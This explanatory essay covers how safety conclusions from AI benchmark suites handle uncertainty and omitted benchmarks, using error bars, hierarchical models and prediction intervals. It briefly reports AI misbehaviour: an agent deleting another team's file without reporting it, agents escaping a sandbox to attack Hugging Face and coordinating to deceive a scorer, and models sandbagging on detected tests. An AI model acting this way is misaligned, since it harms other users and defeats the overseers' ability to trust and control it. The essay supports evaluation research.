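# How safety conclusions should account for benchmarks left out of an evaluation suite

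## What it means for a safety conclusion to depend on a benchmark suite

Evaluators judge the safety of an AI model largely by testing it, and their basic tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the model's responses. An item can be a question, a request the model should refuse, or a task for the model to carry out as an agent. The scorer applies the rule by marking each response safe or unsafe, and can be a person, a program, or a second language model. The unsafe rate is the share of items whose responses the scorer marks unsafe. No single benchmark covers every kind of harm, so an evaluation team runs several. The benchmarks it actually runs make up its benchmark suite.

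The team usually uses the suite's results to draw a conclusion about the model, such as that it rarely helps with weapons or seldom cheats. A different suite would have given different numbers. If the stated uncertainty treats the chosen suite as fixed, the conclusion is conditional on that suite. It leaves open how the model would do on an omitted benchmark, one that could bear on the safety question but was not in the suite.

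The AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. The tracker has 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas. One of them, Reward Hacking, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0 percent.

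The cheating rate depends on whether someone decides that the deletion counts as cheating. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the scoring rule defines which event counts, so a stricter scorer can raise the measured rate while the model stays the same. The ranking of the models also depends on the benchmark. OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest cheating scores, but Faisal reports that Google's newest models are among the strongest on indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared safety rankings across four agent benchmarks and found no more agreement than chance would produce.

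### Four layers of uncertainty

A measured unsafe rate could have come out differently for several reasons. A language model's output is partly random, so the same model can refuse a request on one run and comply on the next. Each benchmark could have contained different, equally good items, and the team could have picked other benchmarks. There may also be hazards that nobody has tested, which no choice of existing benchmarks would have covered. These are separate sources of uncertainty, and an error bar can cover one or two of them while leaving out the rest.

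Statistical work on evaluations deals mostly with run noise and item choice. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses a standard identity to split the total variance of a score into the variance between items in their expected scores ("data noise") and the average variance of repeated answers to the same item ("prediction noise"). Averaging over more runs shrinks only the prediction noise. Analysts cannot observe data noise by rerunning a fixed set of items, so they have to infer it from how scores differ between items. If only one exact set of questions matters, as in a driving test with published questions, they need to consider only prediction noise. Wang argues that in most evaluations people care about the underlying ability, so data noise matters too.

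An analyst needs an assumption to infer anything about items that nobody wrote. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that a benchmark's questions are a random draw from an infinite, unseen population. For scores of 0 or 1, the standard error of the mean is then √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of items. This formula covers both run noise and item choice, but it requires independent items, and many benchmarks violate that requirement. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller's correction for related questions tripled the standard error. The standard error does not account for the choice of suite, since Miller deliberately takes no position on the merits of different evaluations.

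The random draw is an idealization, and a poor one for some benchmarks. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmark articles, which found that 27 percent of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, or choosing items because they were easy to get. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Some error bars cover only run noise, the variation between repeated responses to the same prompt. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed set of prompts and gives each one an unknown probability of producing the behaviour being tested. Each probability has its own independent prior, and repeated responses to that prompt update it. The method assumes that the scorer is perfectly consistent. GPT-4o mini refused 98 of 100 harmful requests when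 the randomness in its word choice was switched off. With the randomness on, the best estimate was that only 94 of the requests had a refusal probability above 95 percent, which a single pass would not have shown.

The resulting intervals apply only to those prompts, and an interval for the population they were drawn from can be much wider. In a second experiment, Longjohn and colleagues had a judge model compare two models' answers to 80 prompts, and put the average probability of preferring one of the models at 51 to 53 percent. Miller's formula, applied to a 52 percent preference rate on 80 prompts with one answer each, gives an interval of roughly 41 to 63 percent. Some of the extra width is run noise, which repeated answers would remove. The rest reflects uncertainty about the wider population of prompts, which the narrower interval leaves out.

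### What a pooled interval covers

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) ran a suite of five safety benchmarks on 24 models. Suppose a team runs a suite of the same size, with 500 items per benchmark and one response per item, and finds unsafe rates of 2, 4, 3, 9 and 2 percent. The scorer has marked 10, 20, 15, 45 and 10 responses unsafe, or 100 out of 2,500, for a pooled rate of 4 percent. The standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 2,500), or about 0.39 percentage points. Taking 1.96 standard errors either side of the pooled rate gives a 95 percent interval of about 3.2 to 4.8 percent.

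The interval estimates only the model's average unsafe rate over the item populations behind these five benchmarks, weighted equally. If the team repeatedly drew 500 new items for each of the same five benchmarks in the same way and collected one response per item, about 95 percent of the resulting intervals would contain that average, provided the items are independent and the model, its settings and the scorer stay the same.

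The interval reflects both run-to-run noise and the choice of items, but with one response per item the team cannot tell how much each contributes. It may be that 100 of the items always draw an unsafe response and the other 2,400 never do, in which case a rerun would give exactly 4 percent again. Or all the items within a benchmark may have the same small chance of drawing an unsafe response, in which case the noise comes entirely from the runs.

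The pooled interval of 3.2 to 4.8 percent does not account for the choice of benchmarks. Four of the five benchmarks have observed rates outside it, at 2, 3 or 9 percent. The interval is for the average, so this is not an error, but it is a reason to be cautious about reading the interval as a forecast for a sixth benchmark. Kaur describes safety evaluation as an inference from test performance to conditions that were not in the test. In Kaur's account, this inference needs enough data to tell signal from noise, test inputs that represent actual use, and robustness that extends beyond the particular test items. The pooled interval helps assess only whether there is enough data.

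### Three kinds of omission

The simplest omission is an existing benchmark that nobody ran on the model. Gray Swan has results for 54 models on its test of safeguards against chemical misuse and for 20 on Reward Hacking. Its report on Gemini 4 Neon lists eight results, although its tracker has 17 benchmarks. Such gaps are common. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which evaluators had used 12 on leading models by March 2024. Evaluators can close a gap like this with time and money. Until they do, the missing result is still well defined, because the items and the scoring rule already exist.

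A second kind of omitted benchmark is one that someone could build for a known hazard. Faisal reports that Gray Swan is working with the chip maker Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks, and each is an omission of this kind until it exists. Experts can describe the hazard and argue about how a model would behave, but the unsafe rate is undefined until somebody chooses the test items and the scorer. Two competent teams might build tests that give the same model quite different rates.

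A suite also leaves out hazards that have no test, including those that nobody has thought of. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) found that only two of 210 benchmarks reach wholly unforeseen behaviour. An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of the problem. Faisal reports that during a run of the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitGym, agents from OpenAI broke out of the sandbox that was meant to keep them offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. Sandbox escape was a long-standing worry, but organised deception of a scorer by a thousand agents was probably much less expected, and it took place outside the tasks that the benchmark set.

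### Why the data need a link to reach an omitted benchmark

Take the most favourable case, an omitted benchmark with known items and a known scorer. What do the 2,500 responses imply about the model's result on it? Write "new" for that result, "data" for the results on the tested benchmarks, and φ for whatever unknown quantities the omitted benchmark shares with the tested ones. By the rules of probability,

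P(new | data) = ∫ P(new | φ, data) P(φ | data) dφ.

Now φ, by definition, contains everything that connects the two sides. For anyone who knew φ, the data would add nothing further about the new result, so P(new | φ, data) is simply P(new | φ), and

P(new | data) = ∫ P(new | φ) P(φ | data) dφ.

The data affect the prediction for the omitted benchmark only by changing beliefs about the shared quantity φ. If the model contains no shared quantity, the joint probability factors into P(new) × P(data). Dividing by P(data) gives P(new | data) = P(new), so the posterior for the omitted benchmark equals the prior.

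The same results can support very different estimates for an untested benchmark, depending only on how the benchmarks' unsafe rates are assumed to be related. If each benchmark has its own unsafe rate, with independent uniform priors from 0 to 100 percent, then 45 unsafe responses in 500 on the fourth benchmark give it an expected rate of about 9.2 percent. The 95 percent range for a sixth, untested benchmark stays at 2.5 to 97.5 percent, and five million more responses on the first five would not change it. If all benchmarks, tested or not, instead share a single unsafe rate, the same data narrow that range to about 3.3 to 4.8 percent.

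A common rate of 4 percent would produce about 20 unsafe responses on each benchmark, with a standard deviation of 4.4, so the 45 on the fourth benchmark almost rule it out. Full independence is also hard to believe, because the same model, with the same safety training, answered everything. That is a good reason to think some link exists, but it doesn't show how strong the link is or whether it extends to the benchmark that the team left out. The team can check a proposed link among its five benchmarks, but applying it to a sixth requires a further assumption.

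The same is true of prompts in the approach of Longjohn and colleagues. Each prompt has its own independent prior, so 100 prompts with 50 responses each do not change beliefs about a 101st. Longjohn and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions do not generalise beyond the fixed prompts. They name hierarchical modelling, in which the separate probabilities come from a common distribution, as a way to let a refusal on one prompt affect beliefs about similar ones. Miller's unseen population of questions also links tested questions to untested ones. Analysts readily accept this link for questions, perhaps because those in one benchmark tend to resemble each other. Benchmarks differ more, so inferring from tested benchmarks to untested ones needs more justification.

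A team that avoids Bayesian methods has the same problem. Without a link, the omitted benchmark's unsafe rate does not appear in the likelihood of the data, so every value from 0 to 100 percent fits the observations equally well. Kaur shows that rescoring or aggregating results cannot increase the evidence a benchmark provides. The proof uses the data processing inequality, a theorem stating that processing a result cannot add information to it. The theorem also applies along the chain from data to φ to the omitted result, so the data can carry no more information about the omitted result than about φ.

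A posterior that equals the prior can still be precise. An expert who was confident before the evaluation that the omitted rate is under 5 percent may stay confident, but that confidence comes from earlier knowledge, and the team should not present it as a finding of the evaluation.

Evaluation teams can handle omitted benchmarks in four ways. First, they can limit the conclusion to the suite and claim no link to benchmarks outside it. Second, they can treat the suite's benchmarks as a sample from a larger population and use the spread of the results to calculate a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the result on a new benchmark. Third, they can look for latent traits, which are unobserved properties of models, such as strictness in refusing, that affect responses on both tested and untested benchmarks. Fourth, they can set bounds on how bad the omitted result could be, without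 estimating it, and give a reasoned argument about whether that would be acceptable.

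## The view that a conclusion holds only for the benchmarks that were run

The most cautious way to treat an omitted benchmark is to claim nothing about it. A team that ran five benchmarks would report only the unsafe rates on those five, with error bars. The argument for this applies even to a large suite, because any set of results fits many incompatible predictions about untested cases, and the results alone cannot show which prediction to believe. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) gives the related advice to limit safety claims to the properties that a test demonstrably measures.

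### Goodman's emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman set out the general problem in 1955. He defined "grue" to describe things that are either examined before some future time t and green, or not examined before t and blue. If every emerald examined so far is green, then every one is also grue, so the observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, the first new one examined after t will be blue.

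The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains why we can't dismiss grue as an artificial word just because its definition mentions a time. Let "bleen" mean the reverse of grue: examined before t and blue, or not examined before t and green. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define green as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen", so for them the definition of green would mention a time. Goodman answered that green is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in far more past predictions, and that we should prefer the better entrenched word when the evidence supports both equally. Philosophers have not settled the matter, and *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) offers another answer.

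Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies the riddle to AI benchmarks. If a model scores well on a set of legal questions, the score fits the description "good at legal reasoning", but it also fits "good at legal questions that come with the relevant text" and "good at spotting patterns in questions from familiar sources". These descriptions imply the same result on every item in the test, but different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires searching for current law. Adding more questions written under the same rules may not distinguish between them.

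Data support a conclusion about an omitted benchmark only if evaluators assume some link between it and the benchmarks that were run, and the riddle shows why the data cannot determine which link to assume. Entrenchment does not help much either, because evaluators have only a short record of predicting results on one safety benchmark from results on another. Reynolds does not rely on entrenchment, and asks evaluators to state how they are extending a result and what evidence supports the extension.

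Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, 75 harmful prompts from the benchmark HarmBench. In English, none of the responses was unsafe. By the Wilson method that Gaikwad uses, a 95 percent interval for that result runs from 0 to about 4.9 percent. The result is consistent with the model refusing these requests in every language, but also with it refusing them only in some languages, including English. Gaikwad then gave the model machine translations of the same prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and 35 of the 375 responses, or 9.3 percent, were unsafe. The interval was reasonable for English prompts but a poor guide to the rate of unsafe responses in the other languages.

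The study is small. A compact classifier model scored the responses, no native speaker checked them, and five translations of one prompt are not independent tests. The exact rate deserves little weight, but at least five responses were unsafe in each of the five languages.

### Reynolds's audit

Reynolds allows an evaluator to extend a result to a stated target if there is evidence for that particular extension, and the paper sets out an audit for checking it.

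The evaluator first describes the source of the evidence and the target of the claim using the same five fields: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded, and the period. The population must be a rule for which cases count, because a label such as "legal tasks" is too vague to compare. A legal benchmark might test one build of a model and record whether its answers are correct. A law firm might test that model together with a search index, a set of prompts and a reviewing lawyer, and record defects in the final memo. People may describe both as tests of AI on legal work, although all five fields differ.

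Next, the evaluator compares the fields wherever one study's conclusion is meant to be used in another. Each mismatch requires separate evidence that the conclusion still applies. Even if all the fields match, the evaluator has to check that the two studies make compatible assumptions and account for the uncertainty of both in the final claim. For example, twenty outputs from one model do not count as evidence from twenty models.

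The audit rests on what Reynolds calls a non-composition principle. Write Warr(C) for "there is enough evidence for inference C, given its intended use". Then

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁).

In words, good evidence for each of two inferences does not guarantee good evidence for the chain that runs one after the other.

A chain of evidence can fail because its studies leave a gap between them. In one of Reynolds's examples, a model answers 90 percent of legal questions correctly when given the text, and lawyers catch 99 percent of the invented citations in an application's drafts. These results do not establish that the reviewed memos are reliable, because neither study measured omissions. If the application overlooks a controlling case on 20 percent of requests, and the lawyers do not search for missing cases, a fifth of the memos are still seriously defective. Reynolds also cites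 a similar problem in practice, from an evaluation by Magesh and colleagues of legal research tools. Vendors had advertised the tools as free of hallucinations because they searched trusted databases, but two of the main products hallucinated on more than 17 percent of queries.

Even links that do meet can give a wrong answer. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the state of its draft (defective or not), and Z the state of the memo after review. By the rules of probability,

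P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) P(D = d | B).

Studies of the review process usually estimate P(Z | D), averaged over systems, but the formula requires P(Z | D, B). The two are equal if the benchmark score adds no information about the review once the state of the draft is known.

In an invented example, system A has the higher benchmark score and produces 10 defective drafts per 100 requests, mostly with subtle omissions, of which reviewers catch 6. System B produces 30, mostly with fake citations, and reviewers catch them all. Across both systems, reviewers catch 36 of 40 defective drafts, or 90 percent. Applying that average to system A predicts defects in 1 percent of its final memos, but the true figure is 4 percent, even though both studies were accurate.

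### The legal-research case

Reynolds illustrates the audit with a constructed case. Employment lawyers at an Ontario firm want to use an AI application to draft memos on whether a termination clause is enforceable and how much notice of dismissal is reasonable. The developer reports a high legal-reasoning score for the underlying model. The firm tests the application on 200 later requests of each type, once with ordinary search results and once with irrelevant but similar-looking cases placed near the top. Before seeing any drafts, two lawyers list the authorities each memo must cite. A defect is a citation that cannot be traced to a source, a cited passage that does not support its point, or a listed authority that is missing from the memo.

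The firm sets its rule in advance. It counts a claim as supported if the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the defect rate after review is below 3 percent and no dead citation remains. It counts the claim as defeated if the lower bound is above 3 percent or a dead citation remains. Anything else is unresolved.

| Request type and search results | Defective drafts | Defective after review | 95% bound | Status |
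|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | at most 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | at most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | at least 5.90% | Defeated |
| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | at least 8.41% | Defeated |

The second row has an observed defect rate of only 1 percent, but the firm cannot yet rule out a rate above its tolerance. To narrow the interval, it could test more altered cases, but it could not pool them with the ordinary cases, because the claim is about the altered condition. A claim about next year's version of the application is also unresolved, since nobody has tested that version.

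The firm reaches these verdicts without using the developer's benchmark. Because it tested only one application, it cannot tell whether systems that score higher on the benchmark make fewer errors on its requests. The firm can rely on its own study instead of inferring from the benchmark, but the benchmark's wider relevance remains as uncertain as before. Similarly, running an omitted safety benchmark would establish a model's result on it, but one model's result would not show that the original suite could have predicted it.

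Reynolds made up the results, so the case illustrates the method but doesn't show that it leads to better decisions. Reynolds suggests testing whether it does by comparing evaluators' decisions with and without an audit.

### Scores with a list of what they do not claim

In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) build a similar discipline into a tool called SimpleAudit. They consider a Norwegian public agency that has to choose between language models when no suitable Norwegian safety benchmark exists. SimpleAudit uses a fixed set of written scenarios, called a pack. For each scenario, an "auditor" model writes a user's messages, the model under test replies over several turns, and a "judge" model grades the conversation from 0 for a critical failure to 4 for a safe result. The score is the average grade, rescaled to 0 to 100, and the tool reports the share of critical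 failures separately.

Gautam and colleagues had no correct labels to compare against, so they checked whether the tool's scores reflected a known difference. They used eight Norwegian scenarios to compare three sizes of a model with copies that had their refusal behaviour removed. With reasonably capable auditors and judges, a random run of the intact model outscored a random run of the altered copy with a probability of 0.89 to 1.00, where chance would give 0.5. The choice of tested model had the largest effect on scores, with a partial η² of 0.52, compared with 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. Partial η² is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation, so the three figures need not add up to 1.

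They also checked how repeatable the scores were. For the intact models, the score from a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points, and the score from nine runs by 0.9 points. Some of that agreement is automatic, because the smaller sets of runs came from the same ten.

Gautam and colleagues kept the scenario pack fixed, which is the most important detail for the question of omitted benchmarks. Estimating how much the choice of pack matters would have taken many more packs and runs than they could manage. Their checks therefore support comparisons on that pack but do not measure the variance between benchmarks.

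Gautam and colleagues therefore allow a user to say that one model scored higher than another, or that the difference is concentrated in certain categories, when the pack, grading rules, auditor, judge and settings are held constant. They do not accept the scores as support for claims of universal safety, complete coverage of hazards, legal compliance or fitness for deployment. If any component changes, they treat the result as coming from a new instrument.

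A further experiment suggests that it is sensible to limit a conclusion to the benchmarks that were run. It compared two model families, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3, on four Norwegian benchmark packs and three English ones. At 27 billion parameters, Qwen led Gemma by 16 points on the Norwegian average and 62 on the English average. The packs differ in subject as well as language, so language may not explain the whole change, but no one could have predicted the size of the English gap from the Norwegian results alone.

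A conclusion limited to the benchmarks that were run can still be strong. Kaur calculates that 299 independent prompts with no unsafe response are enough to rule out an unsafe rate of 1 percent, in the sense that a model with that rate would answer all 299 safely less than 5 percent of the time. Ruling out rarer failures requires far more prompts.

### What a release decision assumes

A serious objection is that somebody has to decide whether to release the model, and a released model will receive requests that the suite did not cover. Suppose release brings a net benefit of 1 unit if the unsafe rate on an omitted benchmark is tolerable, and a net loss of 9 units if it is not. If p is the probability that the rate is intolerable, the expected value of release is (1 − p) − 9p, or 1 − 10p, which is positive only if p is below 10 percent. A company that weighs outcomes this way and releases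 the model is acting as though p is below 10 percent, whether or not it says so. If it holds the model back, it is acting as though p is higher. The company can sometimes delay release and run the missing test, but it cannot do that for every benchmark that might matter. Leaving p out of the evaluation report may only hide the assumption from people who could have challenged it.

Defenders of the view can reply that the assumption is the decision-maker's, and that a scoped report makes this clear. Reynolds separates the evidence from the decision in this way. In the legal case, the 3 percent tolerance and the choice to authorise the application depend on the firm's costs and professional duties, which test results cannot determine. Gautam and colleagues likewise leave the deploying team to show that the scenarios represent its own risks. If evaluators mixed their guesses about untested behaviour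 into the results, readers could easily mistake the guesses for findings.

This reply works well when the open question is how much risk to accept. It is weaker when the question is how the model would behave, because evaluators who have studied thousands of its responses may be able to judge that better than the executive who signs the release. If the same people evaluate and decide, passing the assumption along achieves nothing. At a minimum, the decision-maker needs to know what the evaluation left out. Gaikwad argues that benchmark releases should state which languages, jurisdictions and uses they omit, since otherwise nobody can judge whether the omissions matter.

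Evaluators can also abuse scoping. Reynolds acknowledges that they can rescue a failed claim by narrowing it until it passes. With Gaikwad's data, a developer could drop the five other languages and truthfully report no unsafe responses in 75 English prompts. Declaring the claim before the test and letting outsiders examine it make this harder but do not prevent it. When nobody can get the missing evidence, Reynolds's advice is "not to infer continuity by default", and to use stress tests, sensitivity analysis or a narrower authorisation.

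### New items from the same benchmark

Taken strictly, Goodman's argument rules out much more than conclusions about omitted benchmarks. A model's responses to 500 items also fit the hypothesis that it would fail on item 501, or on the same 500 items tomorrow. If the argument were enough to forbid generalising, a safety evaluation would only record past responses. Hardly anyone wants to limit evaluations to that, so defenders of the view need a reason to generalise to new items but not to new benchmarks.

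Random selection gives evaluators a reason to extend a conclusion to items they did not run. If 10 percent of a large pool of items would draw unsafe responses, the chance that 100 random draws would miss all of them is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The evaluator does not need to know what the unsafe items have in common, because a random sample of that size is unlikely to miss them all. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect, and a model that was safe only during tests would closely resemble a grue emerald.

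In the legal case, Reynolds calls even the claim that the developer's score extends to new questions under the same rules "conditional". The claim depends on the developer having checked that the scorer is reliable and that the test questions did not leak into the training data. The developer should also have held out whole question templates, because new questions from a familiar template are easier than questions from a new one.

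Whether a conclusion can extend to untested cases depends on how the tested cases were chosen, whether they are items or whole benchmarks. Results on items that a benchmark's makers picked because they were easy to find are a weak basis for predicting results on items that another team would write. A team that drew its benchmarks at random from a published list could generalise to the rest of that list for the same reason that it generalises to new items, although a handful of benchmarks would give only a rough estimate.

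## The view that benchmarks are a sample from a larger population

If evaluators can generalise from tested items to new ones, they may be able to do the same with whole benchmarks. On this view, the benchmarks in a suite are a small sample of those a team could have run, and the variation among their results indicates how much the result on another benchmark might differ. The team can then estimate a range for the result on an omitted benchmark, although the range may be very wide.

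### Fixed and random effects

Statisticians can treat something that varies in an experiment, such as the words in a spelling test, as either a fixed effect or a random effect. If they treat the words as a fixed effect, they draw conclusions about those words only, or assume that other words would give the same result. Treating the words as a random effect means regarding them as a sample from a larger set and widening the error bars to allow for the words left out of the test.

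In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, in which researchers test a few words and draw conclusions about language in general. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell Clark's thought experiment, in which people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. One researcher tests a group of people on some randomly chosen nouns and verbs and finds that they do significantly better on the nouns. Another researcher picks different words and finds that people do significantly better on the verbs. Both may have measured their own words accurately, but their tests accounted only for the choice of people, not the choice of words. Testing more people would make each result more significant, but the sample of words would be no larger.

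Ball and colleagues found the same problem when they asked GPT-4 how many times "mango" appeared in random lists of mangos and peaches, using 500 lists for each version of the task. With 15 items per list, GPT-4 was right 61.2 percent of the time, and the usual margin of error was about 4 percentage points either way. Slightly rewording the question raised accuracy to 88.6 percent. With 20 items per list, replacing the two fruits with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered accuracy from 48.2 to 29.6 percent. The usual margin covered the choice of lists but not the choice of wording, so it was only a lower bound on the real uncertainty. Treating it as the full uncertainty would also be a mistake with newer models, because the problem does not depend on how well a model counts.

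Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction to benchmark items in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They separate benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across all potential items similar to those in the set. They evaluated 22 language models on three benchmarks. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy (NIST's summary, *New Report*).

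Both measures concern items similar to those already in a benchmark. The pooled interval of 3.2 to 4.8 percent likewise treats the items as random and the benchmarks as fixed. To say anything about a sixth benchmark, an analyst has to treat the benchmarks as random too.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model does this by giving each benchmark its own unsafe rate and assuming that all the rates come from a common distribution. For benchmark j, with nⱼ items, yⱼ unsafe responses and a true unsafe rate pⱼ, a simple version is

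yⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ), ln(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)) = μ + uⱼ, uⱼ ~ Normal(0, τ²).

The log-odds of an unsafe response, ln(p / (1 − p)), is 0 when the rate p is 50 percent and about −3.9 when it is 2 percent. Across the population of benchmarks, the log-odds has mean μ and variance τ². Together, μ and τ are the shared quantity φ that links tested benchmarks to an omitted one. If τ is zero, all benchmarks share a single rate, as in the case considered earlier, and if τ is very large, the benchmarks are almost unrelated.

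For values of τ in between, the model moves each benchmark's estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the benchmark has less data. Statisticians call this partial pooling. In the example, a τ of about 0.6 would move the fourth benchmark's estimate from 9 to about 8.5 percent, and a 2 percent result to about 2.3 percent.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) built a general framework of this kind, *HiBayES*, at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The framework can represent repeated attempts within items, items within subdomains, and subdomains within domains. They recommend it especially when each evaluation has fewer than 20 data points, because a low score on one reasoning benchmark can then inform the estimate for another. The institute's summary, also titled *HiBayES*, describes a trial in which the method estimated one model's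 performance in each of several domains and overall, and lists estimating correlations across related tasks as a possible extension. So the institute has mainly used the framework so far to improve estimates for benchmarks that it ran.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that methods that ignore the grouping of data gave biased estimates, which can make AI models appear to differ when they do not. It also reports that hierarchical models remain largely absent from AI evaluation. One safety-relevant exception is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which compared novices who had a language model with novices who had only the internet. The researchers analysed the five tasks separately and with partial pooling, and chose a pooled model because it better predicted results left out of the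 fit. Those were individual results from the same five tasks, so the check did not show how well the model would predict results on a sixth task.

Another version, the beta-binomial model, works with the rates directly. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) gives each task's success rate a beta distribution with parameters α and β, which act like counts of successes and failures seen before the test. The analyst also gives α and β a prior distribution and updates it with the data from all the tasks. For a safety suite, one would count unsafe responses instead of correct answers.

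### A range for the sixth benchmark

On the log-odds scale, the five example rates of 2, 4, 3, 9 and 2 percent are −3.89, −3.18, −3.48, −2.31 and −3.89, with a mean of about −3.35 and a standard deviation of about 0.65. If log-odds in the population follow a normal distribution, a 95 percent prediction interval for a sixth benchmark is

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k),

where m is the mean, s the standard deviation and k the number of benchmarks. Inside the square root, the 1 allows for how much the new benchmark may itself differ from the average, and the 1/k allows for error in estimating that average. The value of t is 2.776, from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom. It is larger than the usual 1.96 because five results give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

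The calculation gives log-odds of −3.35 ± 1.99, or −5.34 to −1.36. Converted to percentages, the interval for the sixth benchmark's unsafe rate is roughly 0.5 to 20 percent. The same calculation on the raw percentages would give an interval of about −5 to 13 percent. An unsafe rate cannot be negative, which is one reason to use log-odds.

Suppose the team now runs 100 times as many items on each benchmark and finds the same rates. The pooled interval becomes ten times narrower, about 3.9 to 4.1 percent. The prediction interval does not change, because its formula uses only the five rates. In practice the extra items might reduce the spread slightly, since some of the original differences were probably sampling noise. Subtracting the expected noise lowers the standard deviation from 0.65 to about 0.60, and the prediction interval becomes about 0.6 to 18 percent.

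More benchmarks would narrow the interval, but only up to a point. With 20 benchmarks and the same mean and spread, it would be about 0.9 to 12.5 percent. With an unlimited number, it would still be about 1 to 11 percent, because the benchmarks themselves differ.

The team can also check the method on its own results by leaving out one benchmark and predicting its result from the others. Without the fourth benchmark, the prediction interval is about 0.8 to 8.5 percent, which just misses the actual result of 9 percent. This test is deliberately hard because it leaves out the most extreme of the five results, and a single miss does not discredit the method. But including the fourth benchmark more than doubles the interval's upper limit, which is a reason not to rely too much on the exact limits.

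A simpler calculation assumes only exchangeability, not a normal distribution. Benchmarks are exchangeable when nothing known in advance, including how the team chose them, makes one more likely than another to give a bad result. Formally, exchangeability means that reordering the results in any way leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged (Lin, Frei and de la Peña, 2026, *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*).

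Six results without ties have 720 possible orders, and exchangeability makes them equally likely. The sixth benchmark has the highest unsafe rate in 120 of them, so the probability that it is worse than all five tested benchmarks is 1/6, or about 17 percent. If ties are possible, the probability of a strictly worse result is at most 1/6. With k tested benchmarks and no ties, the probability is 1/(k + 1), so a team would need to test 19 benchmarks to bring it down to 5 percent.

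This figure is the chance before anyone sees the results. Once the team knows that the worst of the five is 9 percent, the normal model gives about an 11 percent chance that the sixth will exceed it. The 1/6 rule needs fewer assumptions, but it does not estimate how much worse the sixth benchmark might be, since rates of 10 percent and 60 percent would both count as worse.

Exchangeability also supports using a hierarchical model. Lin and colleagues draw on Bruno de Finetti's theorem from the 1930s, which shows that if an unlimited sequence of results is exchangeable, one can treat the results as independent draws from a single unknown distribution. Any two results then have a covariance of zero or more, so a bad result on one benchmark should not be a reason to expect a better one elsewhere. The theorem does not show that the unknown distribution is normal on the log-odds scale, and five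 results are too few to check whether it is.

### Generalizability theory

Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory in psychology to study how far a score generalizes beyond the conditions in which it was measured. The analyst first chooses what to compare, such as students or AI models, and defines the universe of generalization, the set of conditions to which the scores are meant to extend. The analyst then estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each condition and each combination of conditions. These estimates can be used to predict how reliable a different design would be, such as one with fewer items and more benchmarks.

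Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses simulated data in which three language models grade 120 written requests by learners of English, with four wordings of the same instructions and five runs of each combination. When one model repeats its grading with the same wording, agreement is about 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the reliability of a single grade is only 0.74 if it is meant to hold for other models and wordings too. Five runs of the same combination raise reliability to 0.78, while four runs spread over two models and two wordings raise it to 0.88.

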